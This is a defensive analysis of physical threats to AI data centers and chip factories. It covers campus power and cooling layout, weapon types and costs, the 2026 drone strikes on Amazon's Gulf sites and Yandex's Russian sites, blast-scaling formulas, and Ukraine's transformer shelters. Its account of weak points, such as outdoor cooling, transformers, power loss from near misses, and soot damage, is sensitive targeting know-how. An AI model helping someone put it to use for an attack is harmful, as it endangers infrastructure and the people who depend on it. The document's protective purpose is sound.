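# Protecting AI data centers and chip factories from military attack: hardening, burial, air defense and dispersion

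## What AI facilities are made of and what might be fired at them

AI facilities are the data centers that train and run AI models, and the factories that make chips for them. Military attack on them was mostly a theoretical worry until 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Ukrainian drones struck data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Owners and governments can respond by adding barriers and spare equipment, building underground, shooting down incoming weapons, or spreading the computing over many sites. How well these measures work depends on what is on the site and which weapons an enemy uses against it.

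### From the power line to the chip

The largest AI data centers are campuses, groups of buildings that share one site, one power supply and one network. Operators measure them by electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would serve around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A little over three-quarters of a campus's power reaches the computers. Cooling and electrical losses take the rest.

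Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, put a cluster of 20,840 Nvidia H100 chips at 25.9 MW. At that rate 100,000 of them need about 124 MW, or perhaps 160 MW with cooling and losses. (Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, print 150,000 MW for a cluster of that size, a slip for 150.)

Power reaches the campus on high-voltage transmission lines, in the United States usually at 138,000 to 345,000 volts. A substation on the site, a fenced yard of transformers and switches, lowers the voltage to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts, and cables carry the power around the campus. Close to the servers, a smaller transformer lowers the voltage again, to 415 volts. Some campuses also generate their own electricity from gas. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas generation and add a grid connection later,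 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

The servers stand in rooms called data halls, which are divided into pods. Each pod is a block of servers with its own transformer, diesel generator and batteries. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a planning design of this kind. Its example has 500 MW of servers in 200 pods and 34 halls, with 200 generators and 800 battery cabinets. At the same ratios, a 1 GW campus, whose servers draw about 770 MW, would have roughly 308 pods in 52 halls. Real campuses vary considerably from these numbers.

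When the grid fails, the batteries take over in about ten milliseconds. They can carry the load for five to ten minutes, more than the one minute or so that the generators need to start and reach full output. Operators commonly keep enough diesel for 24 to 48 hours. After that they depend on deliveries, and in the United States clean-air permits restrict running diesel generators on this scale to short emergencies.

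Spare equipment of this kind is called redundancy. Engineers use N for the number of units a site needs, so N+1 means one extra unit and 2N means twice as many as needed. In an example from Ontiveros and colleagues, a campus drawing 150 MW could run on two large transformers. An N+1 design adds a third, and each then runs at about two-thirds of its capacity. The purpose, according to *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026), is to keep power flowing "under any single failure or maintenance event". Equipment that wears out fails one piece at a time, but an explosion can break a machine and the spare beside it together. A defender can therefore learn little from an N+1 rating about how a site would come through an attack.

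A training campus differs most from an ordinary cloud data center in its network. A cloud site runs many unrelated jobs, such as websites and email, while a training campus may have hundreds of thousands of chips working on one job and constantly exchanging results. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a Wisconsin campus with three buildings on 315 acres and a single network joining all the chips. Microsoft laid out the racks on two floors to shorten the distances between them. Long-distance fiber connects the campus to other Microsoft sites, and the company plans to spread large training jobs across several regions. Short cables speed up training, but keeping them short means packing the most expensive equipment closely together, when a military engineer would recommend spreading it out.

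Dense packing also produces heat. One rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, can hold 72 AI chips and draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does no AI work. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips picks up the heat and passes it to water. Pipes carry the water to cooling machinery, which must be outdoors to release the heat into the air. The Wisconsin campus has 172 fans for this, each 20 feet across. Epoch AI looks for such equipment in satellite images to find data centers and estimate their power, so nobody can realistically hide a gigawatt campus.

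The substation, the cooling plant and usually the generators are outdoors, while the servers, the batteries and most of the network gear are indoors.

### What costs most and what takes longest to replace

Computing hardware accounts for most of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and buildings. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the measure this report uses, the cost is closer to $30 billion. The broker Bernstein estimates about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), and Nvidia has cited $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein attributes $3.4 million of the $5.9 million cost per rack to computing hardware and the rest to physical infrastructure, which gives a hardware share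 of 58 percent, compared with 68 percent in Epoch AI's estimate.

Among the electrical parts, the large transformers in the substation take the longest to replace. Manufacturers build them to order because each transmission line has its own characteristics, and the transformers need a special steel that only one US mill produces. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, cited in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, found average waits of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reported waits of up to four years and that the US imports 80 percent of its large high-voltage transformers. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives waits of three to five years for the very largest.

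Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes the shortage. He told Power Magazine that he can deliver a substation unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and even on his figure, an operator without a spare would wait at least a year. xAI projected that it could build an entire campus to 1 GW in about a year, though the sites in Epoch AI's database take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach that size. Pod-sized transformers and generators are easier to find because they come in standard sizes that many industries use.

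War would probably lengthen the wait for transformers. A Johns Hopkins University study, described in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026), modeled a cut of up to 70 percent in materials from unstable trading partners. With high demand, the modeled US shortfall in transformers over the next four years grew from almost 15 percent to about 25 percent.

The chips may be the hardest thing to replace for a country under export controls. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, points out that Yandex's three supercomputers ran on Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

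A chip factory, or fab, is a clean, vibration-controlled building where machines print and etch circuits onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, and only a few companies, above all Taiwan's TSMC, can make the most advanced AI chips.

### The weapons, from cheapest to worst

The figures below are rounded public estimates. For weapons that come from outside the United States, the prices are often informed guesses.

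| Threat | Typical warhead | Approximate cost of one | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and small drones | None, or 1–3 kg | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | Almost anyone, including armed groups |
| One-way attack drones | 40–90 kg | $20,000–50,000 for the Shahed-136 type | Iran, Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China and others, and some armed groups |
| Cruise missiles | 400–500 kg | $1–3 million | The major powers and a growing number of middle powers |
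| Ballistic missiles | 250–1,000 kg, sometimes more | $1 million to well over $10 million | About thirty states |
| Penetrating weapons | Whole bombs of 900–13,600 kg, mostly steel | Tens of thousands of dollars to around $20 million | Many air forces have the small ones; only the United States has the largest bomb |
| Nuclear weapons | Often equal to 100,000 tonnes of TNT or more | Around $20 million to refurbish one US bomb | Nine states |

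Sabotage needs a person on or near the site, such as an employee, contractor or intruder. Small drones have a range of a few kilometers or tens of kilometers, but they can hit targets in a distant country if someone smuggles them in and launches them nearby. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia in trucks and released them close to bomber bases, some of which were thousands of kilometers from the front.

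A one-way attack drone is a cheap unmanned aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which is driven by a propeller, flies at about 185 kilometers an hour and has a range of well over 1,000 kilometers. A cruise missile is also an unmanned aircraft, but it has a jet engine, flies low at around 900 kilometers an hour and carries about ten times as much explosive. A ballistic missile is a rocket that climbs, arcs over and falls on its target at several times the speed of sound.

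Penetrating weapons have a thick steel case and a delayed fuze, so that they pass through earth or concrete before they explode. The heaviest is the GBU-57, a 13,600 kg American bomb first used in June 2025, against Iranian nuclear sites. Only the B-2 bomber carries it in service, and a country that wanted to copy the weapon would find it much harder to get a suitable aircraft than to pay for the bomb. No surface building survives a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, and a government facing a nuclear attack would have more urgent concerns than protecting its data centers.

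### Why a state might strike

Of the possible reasons to attack a data center, putting pressure on an opponent in an ordinary war is the one with actual cases. Vogt and Kollars write in the Modern War Institute article that data centers attract adversaries who want to inflict harm, signal resolve or disrupt military operations. The sites are fixed and expensive, and banks, payment firms and government offices all suffer when one goes down. Iran's strikes fit that description. Ukraine's strikes were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and Martin expects them to have minimal effect on the global AI race, in which Russia is far behind.

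A state might also strike data centers to deny its enemy military computing. The more an army relies on AI to sort intelligence or plan operations, the more a data center resembles a command post or an arms plant. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two rivals that each try to build up their own AI power and degrade the other's. Each can put pressure on the other's chips, electricity, water and skilled workforce, using missiles, cyberattacks or economic coercion. The model is qualitative, so it does not estimate how likely any of these options is.

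A state might also strike to stop a rival that is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this motive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance because each can sabotage the other's AI projects, through anything from covert tampering to an attack on the data centers. The three argue that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, but other strategists dispute this.

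"Superintelligence Strategy" places physical attack high on its ladder of escalation, after espionage, covert sabotage and open cyberattack, and describes it as likely unnecessary. No state is publicly known to have bombed a data center to stop a rival's AI project.

The motive matters to a defender because it suggests what kind of enemy to expect. A campus in the Gulf is within range of Iranian drones, and Iran has already used them. Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which Vogt and Kollars observe gives some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A state that fired missiles at a campus in Wisconsin would be at war with a nuclear power. It might take that step to stop a rival's breakthrough, or because the war had already begun, and in either case it could send much more than cheap drones.

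### Passive and active defense

Passive defense limits damage without shooting at or jamming the weapon, through measures such as barriers, burial, dispersion, spare capacity and concealment. Hardening is a form of passive defense that enables a structure or its equipment to withstand blast, fragments and fire. Active defense uses interceptor missiles, guns or jamming to stop a weapon before it arrives. Point defense is active defense that covers one site rather than a whole region. A leaker is a drone or missile that gets past active defense.

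Defenders also watch the cost-exchange ratio, which is what they spend to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent to send it. Firing a Patriot interceptor that costs about $4 million at a $35,000 drone gives a ratio of roughly 114 to 1.

Success against cheap drones is little evidence that a site would survive an attack by a major power. Larger warheads are the lesser part of the reason. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive, so a 450 kg warhead reaches only about twice as far as a 50 kg one. A designer with enough land can allow for the extra distance.

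Speed is harder to plan for. A Shahed takes about half an hour to fly 100 kilometers, which gives gun crews time to react. A cruise missile covers the same distance in under seven minutes, and a ballistic missile at five times the speed of sound takes about one minute. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles, which fly at least that fast and can maneuver on the way. They give no interception figures to support this, and it is a stronger claim than most air defense officers would make. But the guns and jammers that work against propeller drones are not built to stop missiles this fast.

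Barriers also protect against only some weapons. A screen that detonates a small drone a few meters short of a wall won't stop a heavy, steel-cased bomb designed to penetrate concrete. A major power can also send several types of weapon at once, check the damage by satellite, and return the next night to strike whatever is still running.

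## What strikes on data centers did in 2026

The first attack came on March 1, 2026, when Iran sent drones against Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on its territory. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which rates data centers for reliability, considers it the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. By the autumn, Russia and Ukraine were also striking each other's data centers. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) notes that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders. The data centers hit in Kyiv were in office buildings. The strikes therefore mostly show how data centers fail without protection against weapons.

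### Blast, power, fire and water in the Gulf

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other but far enough apart that an ordinary accident should affect only one. If a zone fails, the others should take over its work.

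The UAE outage began at 4:51 p.m. local time in one of Amazon's three zones there. Amazon first called it a localized power issue, in a notice relayed in Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). It later reported that "objects" had hit a data center and caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Around 60 of its services went down in the area. A day and a half after the first failure, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities. Two of the three zones were badly impaired. Three large UAE banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan all reported disruptions.

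The drone in Bahrain came down close to the data center without hitting it, but the zone still lost power. Tom's Hardware dates this strike to March 1 too, but the time-stamped copy of Amazon's notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that Amazon first reported trouble in Bahrain on the morning of March 2. The drone may therefore have arrived a day later than those in the UAE.

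Amazon listed three kinds of harm across the two countries: structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting by crews or automatic systems. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers and others suffered damage, that fire suppression flooded equipment, and that cooling systems failed. A large data center holds hundreds or thousands of racks. If 14 is anywhere near the full count of those destroyed, most of the servers that stopped working at that site did so because they lost power or cooling or got wet, rather than because they were blown up.

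Bahrain is the clearest case of damage through loss of power. Amazon said that recovery required repairing the building, the cooling and the power systems, coordinating with local authorities and checking that staff could work safely. About three hours after the first notice, Amazon expected recovery to take "many hours". Five hours later it said at least a day, and by the next day it had stopped giving a date. On April 30 Amazon told customers that the region was still unavailable and that restoring normal operations would take several months, although Pingoru, which tracks cloud outages, marks the incident as resolved on April 21. Amazon had also stopped billing customers for the region. The zone was still down when Amazon gave up on recovering the data in September.

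Amazon restored some service before the buildings were repaired. Its engineers changed the software behind its main storage service to run on the remaining equipment, and within days customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files. Files from before the strikes were harder to recover because many were on machines that were damaged or had no power, and full access depended on repairing the buildings. A customer's log in Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) shows that on March 3 Amazon's control panel was working again, but most of the services underneath it were still offline.

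Amazon had designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone, but in the UAE the drones disabled two of the three almost at once. The third kept running, though some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two. In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026), Patrick Christian of the research firm TeleGeography attributes the failure to simultaneous physical damage at several sites, which standard cloud backup arrangements do not allow for.

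In Bahrain, only one zone failed in March, and the others kept running as designed. This gave customers about a month to move their work to other regions, as Amazon advised, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

The weapon used in April is less certain. *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* (Morales) attributes the damage to missiles and describes an internal Amazon memo in which some zones in both countries were "hard down", meaning completely unavailable. Amazon's public statements attribute the damage to "the conflict in the Middle East" without naming a weapon. Morales also reports that Iran struck an Oracle data center in the same week. That site was in Dubai, and a site belonging to the developer Pure Data Centre Group was also damaged. Much less is public about these two sites than about Amazon's.

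After a June 17 ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain, in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear plant under construction. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reported no effect on Amazon's services, because customers had left long before. Amazon's later account of losing the Bahrain region mentions only the failures of March and April. The claim may be true, but it is poor evidence of what a cruise missile does to a working data center.

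### What Amazon could not recover

On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced which data it had given up on recovering. News reports of the announcement disagree, partly because they use "facility", "zone" and "region" interchangeably. Amazon's own notices, copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, are fairly clear when read in order.

| Zone | Early March | September 15 |
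|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az2 | Badly impaired | Data held only here is beyond recovery |
| UAE, mec1-az3 | Badly impaired | Recovery continues |
| UAE, mec1-az1 | Working, with some services disrupted | Listed as affected; recovery continues |
| Bahrain, mes1-az2 | Without power | Data held only in the Bahrain region is beyond recovery |
| Bahrain, other zones | Working | As above; a second zone failed in April |

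Amazon lost one UAE zone and the entire Bahrain region. The Council on Foreign Relations article by Connor Martin says the lost data had been at two of the three facilities damaged in March, which understates the loss in Bahrain. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) makes a similar mistake by calling the region a facility. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many buildings were ruined, because the company does not usually disclose how many data centers are in each zone.

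The zone mec1-az1 was operating normally in March, but by September Amazon was listing it among the affected zones. Amazon has not explained the change. The zone may have been damaged later, or problems may have spread from the zones it depended on.

Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored exclusively in the lost locations. Customers with a copy in another region could restart from it, and Markovic, in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), reports that most customers had relocated before the losses became permanent. Amazon has not said how much data was lost. It promised updates on the UAE within months and on Bahrain in early 2027, so neither region was back to normal after half a year.

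### Kyiv and Yandex

Russia hit Ukrainian data centers before Ukraine struck Yandex. On September 25, Russian forces attacked a Kyiv office building that houses a Datagroup data center. The attack damaged the building, but Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day, a strike on another Kyiv office building forced the Cosmonova data center inside it to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both attacks. According to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026), the attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, and the one on September 25 killed people.

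Datagroup's backup sites probably explain much of the difference, although the two buildings may not have been damaged equally. The Russian strikes have continued. On December 3 the Russian defense ministry said its drones had hit a data center in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, and that the Ukrainian military had been using it. *Российские дроны поразили центр обработки данных в Киевской области* (2026), from the Russian military's television channel Zvezda, carried the claim and also reported damage to a 330,000-volt substation.

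Ukraine replied on a larger scale. Its drones hit three of Yandex's six large data centers in Russia within four days. Yandex runs the country's main search engine, along with taxi, map, payment and cloud businesses.

The first was a Ukrainian drone strike on a Yandex data center at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on the night of October 7–8. The data center is inside a machine-tool plant, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). A fire broke out and the site shut down. Yandex moved work to its other data centers, but it limited customers' ability to start new tasks, and its network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026).

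The next night drones hit Yandex's data center in Kaluga, which the company had called its most powerful in Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives its capacity as 63 MW and its area as 1.4 million square feet. Several of the modules that make up the building stopped working completely. The third strike, on the night of October 10–11, shut down an entire data center near Vladimir. Yandex then said the rest of its infrastructure was unstable.

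Yandex regularly practiced switching off one of its six data centers and shifting the work to the other five, according to a BBC News Russian report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. The strikes caused a larger loss than these drills covered. If the six sites were equal in size, losing one would add 20 percent to the load on each of the others, and losing two would add 50 percent, before counting the missing modules at Kaluga. After the third strike, the cloud business went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity.

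Meduza argues that Yandex designed its data centers without drone attacks in mind. It cites an October 11 change to the company's user agreement that disclaims liability for such attacks. A change in legal terms is weak evidence about engineering, but the one-site drill also supports the claim.

The outages reached far beyond Yandex's own products because many other companies rented its servers. Russians could not order taxis, pay for things or read their email. Banks, retailers and news sites went down, and two federal systems that track veterinary controls and pesticides went into emergency mode. The authority that runs them blamed a power outage in the Vladimir region, so some of the disruption to those two systems may have come through the electricity supply.

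Consumer services started to return within days. By October 12, search, maps, taxis and email were partly back, although the cloud platform was still in emergency mode. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Others in the market thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of the year.

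On November 10 Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and that the remaining 3 percent was permanently lost. It blamed critical damage to equipment and customers who had not kept backups, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Customers who had turned on automatic backup lost nothing, the company said. The 97 percent figure does not measure how much of the lost computing capacity had returned. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and the company had not said in October how many of them the strikes affected.

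Yandex appears to have recovered much faster than Amazon, but the weapons used may explain less of the difference than the companies' circumstances. Amazon could send its Gulf customers to data centers in Europe, Asia or the United States, and had little reason to hurry expensive repairs in a war zone. Yandex had to serve users inside Russia, with half of its large sites untouched and strong reasons to get the others working.

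Ukraine then struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) reported the strike on October 14. Because the site was unfinished, its loss would delay future computing rather than cause an outage. An Associated Press story summarized in Slashdot's *Ukraine Is Wiping Out Data Centers Across the Border* (2026) also mentions damage to a facility serving the social network VKontakte. The strikes came when Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

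### The dispute over Yandex's supercomputers

The three sites that Ukraine hit also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses to train language models. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was near Vladimir. Whether the supercomputers survived matters more for AI than the outages do, because Russia would struggle to replace their Nvidia chips.

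Four computing specialists interviewed by the Russian science outlet T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished the interviews on October 15. The specialists' main reason was that Yandex cools its machines with outside air, which fans draw in through filters and blow through the server racks. During a fire, the fans can also bring in soot. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, and the metal tracks on a circuit board are very close together, so a thin layer can short-circuit boards that the flames didn't reach. Smoke can also corrode the connections. On this view, cleaning could take months and replacing the chips years.

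Yandex contradicted them on October 26, saying that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The machines would resume training models "once brought back online", so they were still not running two weeks after the last strike.

The specialists reasoned from the design of the buildings, and their argument depends on details such as the state of the filters and whether the fans were running during the fires. Yandex had started to add liquid cooling in the summer, which the specialists thought would protect equipment better, though they doubted that the work was finished. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it also had customers and shareholders to reassure. The move slightly favors the company's account, because Yandex would have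 had less reason to move ruined hardware somewhere safer, but the machines could still have needed cleaning or repair first. Most likely, the computers largely survived, but Yandex could not use them for at least a few weeks.

Even on Yandex's account, the drones interrupted AI training without destroying the chips. The soot argument is also useful to defenders elsewhere, whatever happened at Sasovo, because soot from a fire in one part of a building could ruin equipment in another.

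### What the strikes leave untested

Most of these data centers were cloud facilities. Martin says two of the Yandex sites also did AI work, but neither was comparable to a modern training campus. Kaluga, the largest, had about one-sixteenth the capacity of a gigawatt campus. Its modules could fail separately, and a cloud provider can restart a customer's website on whatever servers are left. A training job that uses every chip on a campus has no equally large site to move to unless its owner has kept one free.

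The losses from a strike on a training campus would probably differ too. The worst permanent harm to Amazon's customers was losing data they had stored in only one place. An AI developer can regularly copy a partly trained model to another country, and would then lose mainly computing time and hardware in a strike. For the same reason, Yandex's 97 percent would be a poor guide to how quickly a training campus could return to work.

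The weapons were mostly drones. The strikes showed that a near miss can cut off a zone's power and that a few strikes in quick succession can exhaust a company's spare capacity. They did not test how well a campus would withstand accurate cruise or ballistic missiles, or penetrating bombs. The April strikes in the Gulf may have involved missiles, but Amazon has not published enough about the damage to distinguish any missile damage from drone damage.

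Amazon's statements can't be used to calculate how well air defense worked, because they describe the drones that got through but give no figures for how many Iran launched or how many the defenders shot down.

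## Protecting a site above ground: barriers, backup power and cooling

A campus on the surface can survive some hits if barriers limit the damage from each explosion and backup systems keep the undamaged servers running. Ukraine has the most experience with such barriers. It has shielded large transformers on its power grid since 2022, and many of the shelters have taken direct hits. Russia's digital ministry drew up recommendations for data centers in October 2026, after the strikes on Yandex.

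### Distance and blast

An explosion sends out a shock wave that weakens quickly as it spreads. Engineers call the distance between the explosion and the building the standoff. To compare explosions of different sizes, they use the scaled distance, Z:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the standoff and W is the weight of explosive. Two explosions with the same Z produce the same peak pressure. For example, 10 pounds of TNT at 20 feet produces the same peak pressure as 80 pounds at 40 feet (Morton, 1967, *Scaling the Effects of Air Blast on Typical Targets*).

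The rule works the same way for drones and missiles. If a drone with 50 kg of explosive blows up 20 meters from a wall, Z is 20 divided by the cube root of 50 (3.68), or 5.43. For a missile with 400 kg, the cube root is 7.37, so Z is also 5.43 at 40 meters. Doubling the standoff offsets a charge eight times as large.

The extra distance offsets only the peak pressure, however. Damage also depends on impulse, which reflects how long the pressure lasts. In Morton's equations, impulse at a given Z grows with the cube root of the weight. The missile at 40 meters therefore delivers twice the impulse of the drone at 20, so a wall that survives the drone could still fail against the missile.

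The first few meters of distance from an explosion reduce the blast pressure the most. According to the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, 100 kg of TNT produces a pressure of 12 pounds per square inch (psi) at 16 meters, 3.6 psi at 33 meters and 1.1 psi at 73 meters. A wall that faces the explosion reflects the wave, which raises the pressure on the wall to two to three times these values. By comparison, a 150-mile-an-hour wind exerts about 0.4 psi on a wall, although it lasts far longer than a blast.

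Standoff, the distance between a building and a possible explosion, is most useful against truck bombs, because a fence can keep a truck away but drones can fly over it. Designers can still place the transformers, generators and cooling plant far enough apart that one explosion doesn't wreck all of them. WBDG's *Physical Security*, a US guide for building designers, warns that inward corners and overhangs can trap a shock wave and amplify it. A plain rectangular data hall avoids most of this problem.

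### Concrete, nets and compartments

Reinforced concrete stops fragments and resists blast. It is much easier to include in a new building than to add to an existing one, because a frame designed for a light roof usually can't carry a concrete one.

Aleksey Ramm, a military commentator for the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, writes in *Пора исследовать методы выведения ЦОД из строя и их защиты* (2026) that many data centers already have an outer shell around rooms with their own walls and roofs. He considers the cooling and power equipment more vulnerable than the servers, which fits what happened in the Gulf. He also says Iran needed ballistic missiles to break Amazon's outer walls before its drones could do damage. Amazon's account of the March strikes mentions only drones, so the double shell may protect less than he thinks.

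Cooling machinery is harder to protect because it has to release heat into the open air. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, with a combined area of about 54,000 square feet, or more than an acre. Sealing them in concrete would block the airflow, but nets and cages let air through. In *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, Ernst recommends tensioned cables over cooling equipment, mesh cages over generators and concrete around critical power equipment. He notes that American companies can install most of these without regulatory approval, but the law forbids them to jam or shoot down drones.

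A net is meant to make a drone explode before it reaches its target, though small drones may also get tangled or break up. A net can reduce the damage from a drone carrying a kilogram or two, but one meant for Shaheds needs concrete behind it, because a few meters of distance isn't enough against a larger warhead. If 50 kg explodes four meters from a wall, the scaled distance is shorter than any in the handbook's table, so the pressure would be higher than in the closest entry, which lists 100 psi in the open and 500 psi on a facing wall.

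The next concern is fire. In 2026, smoke and firefighting water threatened equipment that the explosions had not touched. Dividing the building into compartments limits such damage. Each compartment has fire-resistant walls, sealed openings for cables and pipes, and its own air supply, so that fans don't pull soot from one hall into the next. Ideally, each also has its own sprinklers and drains.

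Each of the 52 halls on the 1 GW campus described earlier holds about 15 MW of servers. If every hall is a separate compartment, the owner loses about 2 percent of the campus in a fire that stays in one hall. That is still more than $500 million in buildings and equipment. The operator could restart training on the remaining chips.

### Ukraine's substations

Russia began its mass attacks on the Ukrainian grid in October 2022. Workers first improvised protection by stacking sandbags and concrete blocks around equipment and putting mesh roofs over it, as Babel's *Concrete blocks and sandbags* describes. In summer 2023 the government settled on three levels of protection and divided the work between the state grid operator Ukrenergo and the State Agency for Restoration.

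*How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), from the news site Censor.net, gives a detailed history, drawing on a parliamentary commission's investigation. A single substation can cover dozens of hectares, so the two heavier levels of protection were only for autotransformers, the large units that connect grid lines of different voltages. Like the main transformers at a campus, they are expensive and slow to replace.

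| Level | Construction | Meant to stop | Approximate cost | Progress in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Gabions (wire baskets filled with rock or sand) and sandbags | Fragments and debris | Lowest of the three | In place at 90 facilities |
| II | Reinforced concrete around each transformer, in some cases with an anti-drone screen | Drone hits and missile fragments | $3–12 million per transformer | 69 transformers enclosed and connected by October, one of them later destroyed |
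| III | Large permanent structure | A direct hit by a single missile | Over $100 million per contract | None finished |

The number of Level I sites is from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025). The dollar figures use an exchange rate of about 42 hryvnias to the dollar.

The range for Level II is wide because the two buyers paid different prices. Ukrenergo paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias per transformer, or about $3 million. The Restoration Agency paid between 200 million and 500 million. The commission found that Ukrenergo's prices were close to market levels and the agency's were three to four times higher. The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, was describing Ukrenergo's price when he told RBC-Ukraine that a Level II shelter cost less than one Patriot missile, or under $3 million. Together the two organizations had spent more than 40 billion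 hryvnias, around $950 million, by October 2025.

Level III proved unaffordable. The agency signed 22 Level III contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias, five times the value of its 22 Level II contracts. Foreign partners would not pay for such an expensive design before it had been tested, and work at most sites stopped in 2024. The agency had spent at least 16 billion hryvnias, or about $380 million, without completing a single structure.

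Level II ran late as well. Ukrenergo and the emergency service did not agree on a full list of requirements until August 2024, and the designs kept changing on the military's advice. Air-raid alerts interrupted work near the front. Some jobs also required Ukrenergo to disconnect a transformer, which a country short of power is reluctant to do. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Kyiv energy research center, told Censor.net that "everyone relaxed" after an easier winter in 2024.

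Corruption added to the delay. In November 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau released recordings in which people discussed raising the kickback on shelters for nuclear power plants from 10 to 15 percent. The substations serving those plants were still largely unprotected in August 2026, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026). Three months later the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported in *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026) that the Kyiv region had finished none of 26 planned shelters and that 1.8 billion hryvnias was in question.

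A company building a new campus could avoid much of this by putting up the shelters before it connected the transformers.

The completed shelters seem to have worked well against drones. Restoration Agency head Serhiy Sukhomlyn described a substation that Russia attacked with up to 20 Shaheds a day, of which five or six typically got through. They damaged the anti-drone screen, but the concrete held and the transformers survived (112.ua, *Protection of Ukraine's energy system*). Shmyhal has said that some shelters withstood up to 20 hits (UNN, *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*).

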